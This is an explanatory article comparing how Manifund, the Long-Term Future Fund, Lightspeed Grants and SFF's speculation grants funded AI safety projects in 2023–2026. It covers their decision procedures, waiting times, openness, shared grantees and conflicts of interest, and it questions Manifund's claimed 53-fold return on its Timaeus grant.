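# Manifund compared with the Long-Term Future Fund, Lightspeed Grants and SFF speculation grants

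## The funders in 2023 and what Manifund said it would do differently

Manifund is a nonprofit funding platform that grew out of Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. In July 2023 it opened a regranting program, in which a donor gives budgets to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who each decide which projects to fund. Most of the money regrantors gave away in 2023 went to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

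In 2023, much of the philanthropic money for AI safety came from funders with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Several of these funders were also longtermist, meaning they prioritized humanity's long-run future and preventing catastrophes that could cut it short. Manifund presented its program as a remedy for faults in how these funders worked.

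### Who gave the money, and whose it was

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was by far the largest funder. Its professional staff gave away mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It planned to give about $700 million in 2023 across all its causes, including global health, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023). Its process suited established organizations with large budgets. For example, *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) lists a grant of $2.96 million over two years to the company behind the discussion forum LessWrong.

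The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of four funds at EA Funds, worked at a much smaller scale. Its fund managers, who were mostly part-time and chaired by Asya Bergal, decided on applications. The fund supported individuals and small groups, using public donations and, for a substantial part of its budget, money from Open Philanthropy. From January 2022 to April 2023 it paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million (Bergal 2023, *April 2023*), an average of about $37,000. The part-time staffing was deliberate. *Closing the LTFF*, EA Funds' later notice ending the fund, explains that the LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they wanted to fund. Manifund gave much the same reason for choosing its regrantors.

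The main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million of his money, and by 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, was also contributing. SFF convened a small panel twice that year to evaluate applications through a procedure it calls the S-process. It funded organizations rather than individuals, and its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists amounts from $22,000 to more than $3.2 million.

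SFF also had a quicker route, the speculation grant, which one person could approve before the next panel met. Eighteen months before Manifund's launch, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) told his readers in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities "in any way I see fit". SFF calls such a person a Speculator, which is essentially a regrantor with a single donor. The program was also larger than Manifund's. According to an early notice from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 20 volunteers had some $10 million between them. By February 2025, its *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* page listed about 40 people and $20 million.

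Lightspeed Grants opened in June 2023 with a planned budget of $5 million. Lightcone Infrastructure ran it under Oliver Habryka, and Tallinn was again the primary funder. It accepted requests for $5,000 to $5 million from individuals, nonprofits, and projects with no charity behind them. Habryka called it a kind of spinoff of SFF, meant to create competition between the mechanisms Tallinn and other donors used to give away money.

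Manifund was the smallest of the five. At launch it had about $2 million to allocate over six months and 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. It expected to be most useful to people and organizations looking for $1,000 to $200,000. Its staff were Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold who worked on Manifund about half time, and one full-time colleague. An anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million and nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets. Manifund chose the regrantors with $50,000 budgets itself and funded those budgets mainly from an SFF grant.

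### Why new funders appeared in 2023

Regranting on a large scale began with the FTX Future Fund, the longtermist foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *The Future Fund’s Regranting Program* (2022) argues that people inside a field may know of the best opportunities when large funders do not. The program began with 21 regrantors and soon had more than 100. By mid-June 2022, the fund had set aside over $100 million for them, and they had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). One was a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, so Manifund's founders had themselves received a regrant.

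After a few months, the Future Fund's staff called regranting the model they were most excited about. They judged that they would not otherwise have known of most of the projects, and that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as their open call for applications. More than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. The staff planned a more systematic review for October 2022, the month before FTX collapsed. Manifund was therefore relying on a promising precedent with limited evidence behind it. Manifund wrote in its launch post that the program had distributed about $100 million in six months, but that figure may be the amount set aside rather than the amount paid.

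According to Skoglund and Jona, FTX's collapse removed several hundred million dollars a year that longtermist projects had expected to receive. They counted five new grantmaking bodies in 2023, including Lightspeed and Manifund. Four of the five committed only $8.5 million to $9.7 million between them, and it was unclear how much of that was additional money. The new funders could not replace the money lost with FTX, but they could offer other ways of deciding on grants at a time when, as Manifund recalled in its review of 2023, applicants were waiting especially long for answers. Manifund's anonymous donor, whom Chen met in May 2023, had liked the FTX Future Fund's regranting program and wanted to fund regrantors of their own.

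Open Philanthropy and the LTFF were separating during the same months. Since 2021, Bergal had chaired the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, which paid the whole operating budget of EA Funds, so an applicant rejected by both may not have received two fully independent judgments. In August 2023, EA Funds announced that Bergal would step down as chair and that Open Philanthropy would temporarily match other people's donations instead of making a fixed grant. The two organizations wanted funders to have more diverse views. They also hoped that small and medium-sized projects would rely less on a single source of money, and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Lightspeed and Manifund had opened before the announcement, but they were responding to the same concern that the field had too few independent funders.

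### Manifund's case to the funders it criticized

Chen applied to Lightspeed for $500,000 within twelve hours of the launch. About 60 percent was to go to new regrantors, 30 percent to larger budgets for those who had done well, and the rest to operations. Chen wanted to back "unusual/offbeat individuals", including some with no link to effective altruism. The general complaint was that EA funding was "overly centralized, opaque, and glacial".

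Chen attributed this view to Lightspeed as well, with some justification. When he launched Lightspeed, Habryka wrote that application forms were needlessly complicated, that replies could take months, and that donors often held back to see whether someone else would pay first, which he called "donor-chicken". Habryka had made grants for more than five years at the LTFF and SFF, so the criticism did not come only from disappointed applicants. But both men were promoting new programs and had reason to make the old ones look bad.

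A larger application went to Open Philanthropy, for $5 million in unrestricted funding. There Manifund (2023) listed four things that set it apart from other longtermist funders:

- It had the habits of a technology startup: it moved quickly, automated its work and talked to its users.
- It published every project, grant amount and written explanation. It expected this to build trust, show applicants what funders wanted and let new grantmakers establish a track record.
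- It cared about the experience of grantees, because its staff had applied for grants themselves and knew the long timelines, missing feedback and confusing procedures.
- It decentralized decisions where that made sense, since the limited time of central grantmakers had held good projects back.

Only decentralization requires regranting, since any central fund could publish its reasoning, answer its mail faster or build a better website. SFF had already decentralized some of its decisions through the Speculators. Manifund added the combination of individual discretion and a public record of who had used it and why, whereas the Future Fund had kept its list of regrantors private.

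Readers of the launch post immediately pointed out that regrantors tend to fund people they know, so a narrow group would reproduce the narrowness of the existing system. Manifund's staff conceded that the first cohort leaned heavily toward the San Francisco Bay Area, and they invited applications from elsewhere. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had basically no effect on what he funded. The published list of regrantors also let another reader object that Chen's full-time colleague, who was also his wife, held a $50,000 budget without experience in grantmaking. Chen answered that the two of them needed to make grants to build a good grantmaking tool, and that the main donor knew of the arrangement.

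Manifund (2025) expanded its argument when it announced ten regrantors for that year and $2.25 million raised so far. It wrote that regrantors can approach people with offers of money, while Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF mostly wait for applications. It also claimed that regrantors offer feedback, introductions and mentorship, much as a small early investor helps a startup, and that Open Philanthropy's program officers and the LTFF's fund managers were often too busy to do this because each was responsible for hundreds of grants.

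Manifund's review of 2023 only partly supports these two claims. Manifund credited regrantors with initiating 16 grants in a year when it funded 54. The regrantors with the largest budgets were busy, and $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. As for support, staff saw little contact between grantmakers and grantees after a grant went out. Manifund seems to have learned from this, since its 2025 criteria for regrantors included having time for the work, ideally at least five hours a month.

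### Rival and partner

Despite its complaints, Manifund did not propose to replace the other funders, and it told Open Philanthropy that it hoped to help the funder decentralize. Chen's application to Lightspeed named Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager at the LTFF, as a reference. As a measure of success, Chen aimed to move about $10 million by the end of 2023 to grants that Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF would consider at least comparable to their own. (Manifund sent projects about $2.06 million that year.) He also hoped to discover people who would become full-time grantmakers at established funders, which he thought had too few. He suggested that three or four such recruits might justify the cost of the whole program.

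Because Manifund published everything, it advised people with sensitive projects to apply to the LTFF, SFF or Open Philanthropy instead. In 2025 it still left organizations' yearly budgets to Open Philanthropy and SFF, which moved more slowly but had far more money. In the comments on the launch post, Chen described Manifund as "one small player" among many and said he respected centralized grantmakers, some of which had funded him. But he also called the experience of applying for EA grants "awful to date".

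Manifund's applications to Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed both failed, and its review of 2023 gives no reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published a table of Lightspeed's grants, with $9.62 million recommended in total, that includes the LTFF but not Manifund. Tallinn's money still reached Manifund through the SFF grant that funded the smaller regranting budgets. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023) puts SFF's contribution at about $0.4 million of the roughly $2.4 million Manifund had raised since its founding.

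*Quick thoughts on Manifund's application to Open Philanthropy*, written in September 2023 by the forecaster and researcher Nuño Sempere, assessed the prospects of the public application. Sempere disclosed that Manifund had given him a $50,000 regranting budget, which could plausibly affect his judgment. He considered EA Funds the closest comparison and thought it was weak on technology and stuck with slow, irritating software. Manifold had already built a far better product than Hypermind, an older play-money prediction market, and he found it very plausible that Manifund could similarly outdo EA Funds.

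The analogy is limited because people can tell within minutes which of two prediction markets is easier to use, whereas the quality of a grant may take years to show and does not depend on the website. Sempere distinguished between the two. He considered Chen's engineering time a major drawback, because Chen could have spent it on other valuable work, and wrote that the value was "still to be determined". He proposed comparing the value of the grants that Manifund, EA Funds, SFF and Open Philanthropy made in 2023.

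## How each funder decided on a grant, how fast and how openly

Suppose an AI safety researcher needed $50,000 for a six-month project in 2023. Manifund, the LTFF, SFF's Speculators and Lightspeed all considered requests of that size, though SFF would have needed an organization to receive the money. The funders differed in how many people had to approve a grant and in how their decisions were later judged.

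### One regrantor or a few fund managers

At Manifund, the researcher had to convince one regrantor, who committed part of their budget and wrote a public explanation. Staff reviewed the grant before releasing the money. They could veto it for any reason, although they promised to defer strongly to the regrantor's judgment. Regrantors could fund their own projects, which staff examined more closely. Manifund supported charities, individuals and sometimes companies, but as a US charity it did not allow donations to political campaigns.

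A $50,000 grant would have used up a smaller regrantor's entire budget, so the researcher realistically needed either someone with a large budget or contributions from several people.

The LTFF accepted applications all year round. In a public question session hosted by Linchuan Zhang (Linch) in September 2023, a fund manager explained that for most grants, one manager did the evaluation and the chair then checked it quickly. Two or three people typically rated each application, and more did so if it was large or close to the funding bar. The LTFF was therefore more like Manifund than the word "centralized" suggests, since one person did most of the evaluation at both. However, an LTFF manager needed a colleague's agreement and used a common funding bar, while a Manifund regrantor could use their own.

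The LTFF also raised its common bar at the end of 2022, when less money was available. According to Bergal, the new bar would have excluded 28 percent of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund accepted 37.4 percent of all applications and 50 percent of those that passed an initial screening, which implies that it screened out about a quarter of applications.

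### How SFF judged its Speculators

A single Speculator could also approve the $50,000. The applicant still had to submit a full application, because SFF would evaluate the project in its next S-process round, after the money had gone out. If the total recommended in that round exceeded the speculation grant, SFF recommended paying the difference. For example, if the total was $120,000, the project received another $70,000. If it was only $30,000, the project received nothing more but kept its $50,000.

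The round also determined how much the Speculator could give away next. The Survival and Flourishing Fund illustrates this with an imaginary Speculator, Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute:

1. SFF subtracts the grant from Alice's budget, leaving $150,000, and records an impact future in her name.
2. The evaluators in the next round state how much each dollar to the Beta Institute is worth compared with the round's most valuable dollar, which counts as $1. On this scale they value the $50,000 at $33,000.
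3. Tallinn chooses a total amount for replenishing all the Speculators' budgets. SFF divides it by the combined value of their grants, which gives a multiplier, in this case 3.
4. SFF adds 3 × $33,000 = $99,000 to Alice's budget, which becomes $249,000.

Alice's budget is a spreadsheet entry that records how far SFF plans to follow her advice, and she never receives the money herself. If she is also an evaluator in the round, SFF removes her valuations before settling the impact future.

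With a multiplier of 3, Alice breaks even if the evaluators value her $50,000 grant at about $16,700, a third of its face value. But the multiplier also depends on the other Speculators, because Tallinn fixes the total and each Speculator's share depends on how their grants compare with everyone else's. The program grows if Tallinn's total exceeds what the Speculators spent, and shrinks if it falls short.

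This gives Speculators a reason to choose carefully, but it depends on the opinion of a panel that may meet only months after the grant, often too soon to know what the project achieved. Speculators who want larger budgets therefore have an incentive to fund what they expect the panel to like. They can still back a project they expect it to undervalue, but their budgets will probably shrink.

Manifund had no such formula. Chen wanted to give larger budgets to regrantors who had done well, and donors could read the published explanations and decide whom to trust with more money. This approach is better for regrantors who make an unpopular choice that succeeds years later. But it depends on donors taking the time to look, and no one has to evaluate a particular grant by a particular date.

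### How Lightspeed shared the cost between evaluators

Lightspeed's main round had about five evaluators. Each listed the grants they would make if they were the only evaluator, with a budget the funders had assigned them. Software then looked for projects that more than one evaluator had funded. If four evaluators each gave a project $1,000, the project received $1,000 rather than $4,000, and each evaluator got $750 back. They spent these refunds on the next projects on their lists, which could create more overlaps and refunds. The software repeated the process until the refunds were close to zero.

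The same rule applied when evaluators disagreed about the amount. Suppose one wanted to give the researcher $50,000 and another only $20,000. They would split the first $20,000, paying $10,000 each, and the more enthusiastic evaluator would pay the remaining $30,000 alone. A project therefore needed only one evaluator who ranked it highly enough, not a majority. Funders could read the evaluators' reasoning and change their contributions or withdraw before the round ended.

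The procedure was meant to prevent double funding and the "donor-chicken" Habryka had complained about. Habryka later estimated that the round took about eight months of Lightcone staff time, plus $20,000 for each of the five evaluators, and that running further rounds would cost about $500,000 a year.

Lightspeed offered venture grants for urgent requests. In 2023 it had no separate group to make them, so it let SFF's Speculators fund its applicants from their existing budgets. Urgent applications to either funder therefore went to much the same people.

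### Promised and actual waiting times

The LTFF promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, so about half of applicants waited more than four weeks. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, and the large gap between the two figures suggests that some decisions came very late. The median may also understate how long successful applicants waited if it includes quick rejections, and one reader asked for separate figures on successful applications.

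Zhang called the delays "obviously very bad". They were partly due to a shortage of money, as the fund was holding back projects it would have funded under its old bar while it waited for donations or looked for another funder for them. Another team member blamed a roughly fivefold rise in applications over one to two years. Bergal's figures show a smaller increase, from 35 applications a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, though this was still a heavy load for a mostly part-time staff.

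When a critic wrote that the LTFF could not manage the basics, Zhang called this fair. He suggested Manifund to donors who wanted a faster alternative but gave no response times for it. Caleb Parikh, another fund manager, objected that he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and SFF. A reader with experience in nonprofit fundraising guessed that two months was still faster than 80 percent of institutional funders. The LTFF was probably quick for a foundation but slow by the standard it had set for itself, which applicants had planned around.

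Lightspeed promised an answer within 14 days to people who asked for a venture grant and within 60 days to everyone else. At the launch, Habryka was very confident of meeting the 60-day deadline. He also expected to meet the 14-day one, but warned that this might mean rejecting many people.

Applications closed on July 6, 2023. On July 29, Lightspeed emailed the more than 200 applicants who had asked for both a venture grant and consideration in the main round. It told them that the time for venture grants was over and that they could expect a final decision around August 14 and any money by the end of August. Habryka later recalled that everyone had heard within two weeks whether they would get an urgent grant, and that the main decisions had come out on time or a week or two late. His claim about urgent grants is hard to reconcile with the July email, unless applicants had already received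 a separate answer. One applicant, who wanted to monitor wastewater in Nigeria, heard nothing for months because Lightspeed's email had bounced.

SFF set no deadline for deciding on speculation grants. A Speculator could approve one as little as a week after the request, but some waited to see who else applied to the round. In 2026 SFF wrote that most organizations received the money within a month of approval.

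A forum commenter and Habryka disagreed about whether any of this made the S-process fast. The commenter thought it was a strange choice for a program named Lightspeed, because no one had ever run it quickly and one missing input could delay the whole calculation. But the commenter praised Lightspeed for giving applicants a clear date, and cared more about how late a decision was than about the total wait. Habryka replied that the commenter had misunderstood the system, because speculation and venture grants were "by far the fastest grant-decision mechanism" he knew of.

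SFF speculation grants are quick because one person can make them before the panel has finished. Manifund's regranting also lets one person make a grant. A full SFF round takes six to eight months, partly because the evaluators need time to read. The funding calculation itself does not require that long, since Lightspeed completed its round in a little over two months from launch.

### What applicants and the public could see

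The LTFF came closer to Manifund's practice of publishing everything than Manifund's criticism might suggest. Of its 327 grantees from January 2022 to April 2023, 52 (16 percent), whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked it not to publish a report. The fund listed the remaining grants publicly and explained some of them at length.

Some of these explanations were unusually frank. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of the alignment researcher Alexander Turner's work, but recommended $220,000 for him because Turner's results had been more interesting than Habryka expected. But the report covered sixteen months of grants at once, and Habryka complained at Lightspeed's launch that the LTFF was publishing fewer write-ups than before.

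SFF published its recommendations but let Speculators stay anonymous. In February 2025 it named 18 of its about 40 Speculators. Lightspeed showed applications to its staff, evaluators and funders, and warned applicants that these people might publish their evaluations.

Manifund was also the most open about projects that had not yet found funding, since anyone could browse them. In the LTFF's question session, a reader asked the fund to publish the applications it would have supported with more money, and its scores for them, so that donors could fund the projects directly. The reader pointed out that Manifund already collected applications in public, but they were still hard to evaluate. An endorsement from the LTFF would have helped donors choose.

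A later critic argued that Manifund, despite its openness, did not make clear to applicants how hard it was to get money. At other funds, someone with the power to make a grant evaluates each application, but the critic thought there was a good chance that no one with a budget would ever evaluate an application on Manifund. The critic estimated by eye that about two thirds of the open projects were unfunded, which was better than the critic had expected, and suggested that Manifund publish the success rate on its application page.

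Chen replied that the bar for a substantial grant was not very different from that of other AI safety funders, but that those funders did not display the projects they had turned down. He thought the homepage gave a good idea of what succeeded. He agreed that regrantors were less active than he would like, and said they made many of their grants in the last months of the year. The critic saw this as another problem, because applicants could not know that their chances rose late in the year.

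Chen's comparison is reasonable on the difficulty of getting funded, but it does not address the complaint about reading. An applicant the LTFF rejected at least knew that the fund had made a decision, while one whose Manifund page went unfunded could not tell whether several regrantors had rejected the project or none had opened it.

### The procedures in 2026

SFF's speculation grants began as a shortcut and became the normal way into its main rounds. By 2025 an applicant needed one to be sure of consideration. The panel's evaluators can add an application without one, but more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. So in most cases the Speculators now also decide which projects the panel will evaluate.

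Even with this filter, the panel had too much to read. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had taken part in four SFF rounds, described a process "clearly breaking down" under more than 200 applications. SFF expected evaluators to spend about 30 hours on a round, or roughly nine minutes per application, and they had to skim every one. Mowshowitz consistently spent more than the suggested time, sometimes several times as much, and still felt short of time.

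In July 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure announced a successor to Lightspeed. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform on which several funders give money together every three months. Habryka expected them to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, while Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million and the LTFF about $2 million. Funders pay a 5 percent fee on top of their grants, and 2 of those 5 percentage points go to the evaluators.

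Lightcone Commons divides costs by the size of each participant's budget, whereas Lightspeed's published example divided them equally. If funders with budgets of $10 million and $2 million both want to pay for the $50,000 project, the first pays about $41,700 and the second about $8,300. Funders can choose projects themselves or pass their money to evaluators they trust, and no funder can block another's grant. A participant could still save money by leaving out a project that others seemed certain to support. Mowshowitz accepted that people could game the system somewhat, but thought it would be obvious if they did.

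The new platform dropped SFF's requirement for a speculation grant and lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. Staff read and rate every application when it arrives. The platform also imported recent applications from Manifund and the LTFF, which partly addresses the complaint that Manifund's applicants might never reach a funder.

For urgent cases, funders can appoint direct grantors, who resemble SFF's Speculators but are repaid differently. If Alice were a direct grantor and gave the Beta Institute $50,000, the first $50,000 allocated to the institute in the next round would go back to her, returning her budget to $200,000 rather than raising it to $249,000. The funder who appointed her would decide on any increase. The platform encourages funders to reward grants that turn out highly valuable, and to cover part of the loss on projects that narrowly miss funding in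 the round. It combines automatic repayment, as at SFF, with the kind of personal judgment Manifund relies on.

One reader objected that applicants might wait two to five months for a decision. Habryka answered that after the first round the average wait would be closer to two months, that direct grants would be much faster, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027. He predicted that Lightcone Commons would become the fastest funder of its size by a wide margin. He had planned to announce the first round's grants by about October 23, 2026. Lightcone Commons had decided on them and posted a report by November 14.

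On the new platform, funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see applications by default. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, each funder chooses whether to make its grants public, and each evaluator chooses whether to publish their ranking. The platform has no equivalent of Manifund's rule that every grant comes with a public explanation.

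## Projects that several of these funders paid for

Manifund, the LTFF, Lightspeed and SFF chose grants in different ways, but they often chose the same people. Five grantees show how they overlapped:

- Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior such as deception
- Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training
- MATS, a program that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors
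- Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally
- Neuronpedia, a website where researchers look up what the parts of a model respond to

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published Lightspeed's grant amounts alongside its own in its announcement for the second half of the year. Bergal covers the LTFF's grants up to April 2023. Manifund and Open Philanthropy published each grant separately, as in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023).

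| Grantee | Funder | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 | June 2023 |
| Apollo Research | SFF | $490,000, all of it as a speculation grant | 2023, before the second round ended |
| Apollo Research | Manifund | about $335,000 | from August 2023 |
| Apollo Research | Lightspeed | $277,169 | second half of 2023 |
| Apollo Research | Tallinn, through Survival and Flourishing .Com | $115,331 | second half of 2023 |
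| Timaeus | Manifund | $143,200 | from August 2023 |
| Timaeus | Lightspeed | $29,400 | second half of 2023 |
| Timaeus | SFF | $426,000 | second half of 2023 |
| MATS | LTFF | $316,000 | June 2022 |
| MATS | SFF speculation grant | $885,000 | 2023, before the second round ended |
| MATS | Lightspeed | $297,818, covered by the speculation grant | second half of 2023 |
| MATS | SFF | $48,000, covered by the speculation grant | second half of 2023 |
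| MATS | Open Philanthropy | $732,631 | November 2023 |
| MATS | Donors on Manifund | about $190,000 | for winter 2023–24 |
| Joseph Bloom | LTFF | $50,000 | February 2023 |
| Joseph Bloom | Manifund | $25,000 | July 2023 |
| Joseph Bloom | Lightspeed | $52,000 | second half of 2023 |
| Neuronpedia | Manifund | $2,500 | July 2023 |
| Neuronpedia | LTFF | not stated | 2024 |

SFF's table lists Lightspeed's grant to Joseph Bloom as "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study". In a progress report on Manifund, he described his work on trajectory models, which learn from recorded sequences of actions, and mentioned a Lightspeed grant for six more months. By then he had moved on to sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into concepts that people can recognize.

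### Why the amounts cannot simply be added

The three amounts for MATS in SFF's table add up to $1,230,818, but only the speculation grant of $885,000 was due. Lightspeed had divided its grants into two tranches. According to SFF's notes, the speculation grant replaced SFF's recommendation and Lightspeed's second tranche, but any first tranche was still payable. MATS had no first tranche, so it was due nothing more.

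By contrast, Orthogonal, an alignment research group, was due $713,000 in all. Lightspeed had put $438,000 of its $493,000 in the first tranche, and this came on top of a $275,000 speculation grant. Timaeus had no speculation grant, so its two amounts add up to $455,400.

SFF and Lightspeed ran their rounds at the same time with different evaluators, but their applicants were similar and Tallinn was the largest funder of both. To avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both, Lightspeed set its amounts first. SFF's evaluators and funders then took those amounts into account and aimed for a combined total.

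SFF's $48,000 for MATS came on top of Lightspeed's $297,818, so it is not a sign of a low opinion of MATS. The two recommendations totaled $345,818, about 39% of the $885,000 that MATS had already received through SFF's speculation grants.

Money that passed through another funder can also be counted twice. Lightspeed recommended $197,659 for the LTFF, and SFF recommended $564,000. If the LTFF granted some of this money to a researcher, adding up every funder's grants would count it both as a grant to the LTFF and as a grant from the LTFF. The same applies to money from Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45 percent of the LTFF's funding in 2022.

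### Who paid first

Neuronpedia is an example of a project that Manifund funded before larger funders did. Its founder, Johnny Lin, had built a game in which players explained what individual neurons in a language model respond to. On the project's Manifund page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen explained that his $2,500 was a retroactive grant for work he valued at $10,000 to $20,000. He was confident in his judgment of web apps but had little idea whether this one would help AI safety. Another visitor enjoyed the game but could not see how it would help AI safety.

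Lin later dropped the game and, with Bloom's help, turned the site into a research tool. His grants had run out by February 2024, and he was paying the costs himself when he applied to the LTFF, which then funded him. Chen has since called his Manifund grant to Lin one of his most prescient. But at about the time of that grant, a funder that the comments call only "EV" also approved $25,000 for Lin. Manifund's grant came early, but it was a small part of the money that kept the project going.

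Manifund funded Timaeus a few months before SFF and Lightspeed did. When Timaeus's founders applied to Manifund for a six-month project, they had no other funding for it, but they had already sent similar, broader requests to Lightspeed and SFF. Four Manifund regrantors, Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, gave $143,200. A larger sum from SFF and Lightspeed followed in the fall.

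In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Manifund's review of its earlier grants, Richardson (2025) thought Timaeus would probably have received its other funding anyway, but credited Manifund with helping it start several months earlier. Jesse Hoogland, Timaeus's founder, was "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support had also played a significant role in winning later grants. Hoogland knew when his team could start work, but he had less insight into why SFF's evaluators chose to fund it, and he was praising a funder he might need again.

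The team wasn't entirely new to funders either. It had run a 2023 summit on singular learning theory (SLT), the mathematics behind its research, and SFF's table lists a $20,000 speculation grant to the organizers of an "SLT Summit".

Manifund funded Apollo after larger funders had already given it enough money to start. Open Philanthropy's startup grant and SFF's speculation grant total $2.03 million, which matches the $2 million that Manifund (2026) says Apollo received before Manifund's grant. Manifund called its grant "less exciting" than some of its others for that reason. Its payment record shows that most of the grant, $310,249, was paid out in a single withdrawal. Manifund provided about 12 percent of the money Apollo received from the funders in the table.

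The LTFF funded both MATS and Bloom well before Manifund did. It gave Bloom $50,000 for six months of research, Manifund's grant paid for roughly the next six, and Lightspeed's was for six more. Together, the grants covered about a year and a half of work, though none of the three funders had committed to all of it.

Manifund's effect is easier to identify for MATS. MATS reported that donations through Manifund paid for 8.5 additional scholars in winter 2023–24, at $22,400 each. Open Philanthropy supported the same group of scholars, but the extra places depended on the smaller donations through Manifund.

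Manifund's grants could also bring in a larger funder. The researcher Gavin Leech received $9,000 from two regrantors in 2024 to update his survey of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after one of its employees read about the project in a Manifund forum post.

### The same donors and the same people

The funders also supported one another. SFF gave to the LTFF and paid for most of Manifund's smaller regranting budgets. In February 2022, the LTFF gave Chen and his two co-founders $200,000 to build Manifold Markets. Zhang, who evaluated that grant, saw it mainly as an investment in a strong software team. By June 2023 he was less certain of its value, but he was excited to see the team experimenting with regranting.

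Besides running Lightspeed and evaluating grants for the LTFF, Habryka worked on the software for SFF's speculation grants. Lightspeed recommended money for the LTFF, and SFF recommended $410,000 for Lightcone, which he led. Both programs used panels of evaluators, so these recommendations do not show that Habryka favored his own organizations. But an applicant who turned to a second or third funder might still have dealt with him again.

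Several grantees became grantmakers, and some people were both at once:

- Marius Hobbhahn received two LTFF grants in 2022, took part in MATS and co-founded Apollo. In 2025 he became a Manifund regrantor, and he later gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone.
- Adam Gleave was an LTFF fund manager from 2020 to 2022. According to Manifund's list of regrantors, he also led FAR AI, a research nonprofit for which Lightspeed and SFF together recommended $876,577 in late 2023.
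- Joel Becker received $27,248 from the LTFF in October 2022 and became a Manifund regrantor the next year.

Two of the regrantors who funded Timaeus had ties to it through MATS. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland there, and Kidd was the program's co-director. MATS lists Timaeus among the organizations its alumni have founded, so Timaeus's success also helped Kidd's program.

Readers of Manifund's launch post had worried about ties like these, which can lead people to overrate those they have trained or worked with. Manifund's design made this more likely, since Manifund expected most regrants to start with a conversation between regrantor and recipient.

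Richardson treated the connection between Hubinger and Hoogland as an advantage. A donor might know that Hubinger was an expert, but only Hubinger knew from working with Hoogland that Hoogland's next project was worth funding. Few people could judge such a new line of research in 2023, and barring anyone who knew the founders would have excluded some of the best informed. Richardson also pointed to endorsements from two researchers who were not regrantors, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, both of whom had received LTFF grants.

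Regrantors can limit the problem while still using what they know. When Kidd supported another project, he disclosed his positions at MATS and elsewhere and paid only part of the cost, which left room for other donors and reduced his conflict of interest. A second donor is a useful check, but a weaker one if both donors belong to the same circle, so support from four of these funders does not necessarily mean four independent judgments in a project's favor.

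### Manifund's claim of a 53-fold return

In 2026 Manifund argued that its grant to Timaeus had by itself justified the whole regranting program. Timaeus had merged that June into Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit, which then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

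Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats donors to Timaeus as if they had invested in a startup:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors.
2. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant, or $32 million.
3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. Manifund's $143,000 would therefore now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting since 2023.

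The calculation treats each year's donations as a single round of investment, and assumes that donors bought the same share of the credit for Timaeus's work every year. The first assumption undercuts Manifund's argument, because if everyone who gave in 2023 earned 53 times their money, the $455,400 from SFF and Lightspeed is now worth $24.3 million, and Manifund gets no extra credit for having paid first.

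The comparison with the $5.2 million budget also assumes that Resolution receives its full $160 million grant. Only $108 million is guaranteed, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million depends on hiring and the need for computing power. Based on the guaranteed amount alone, Manifund's stake would be worth about $5.15 million, slightly less than its budget.

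The calculation also leaves out dilution, which happens when a startup sells more shares and early investors' percentages shrink. If each year's donors had bought 20 percent of the credit, three later rounds would reduce the $7.6 million to about $3.9 million. But Manifund may have given Timaeus too little credit, since it thought roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. Crediting Timaeus with half of the full grant would put the stake at $19 million before dilution.

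Even with better figures, the main problem with the calculation is that it treats later funding as impact. The $160 million shows that one large funder has high hopes for Resolution, but it will pay for research that has mostly not happened yet, and Resolution describes its projects as bets that could all fail. The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without Manifund. If Richardson was right that Timaeus would probably have found other money, Manifund's contribution was mainly an earlier start. That could still be worth far more than $143,000, but the size of a grant three years later does not measure its value.

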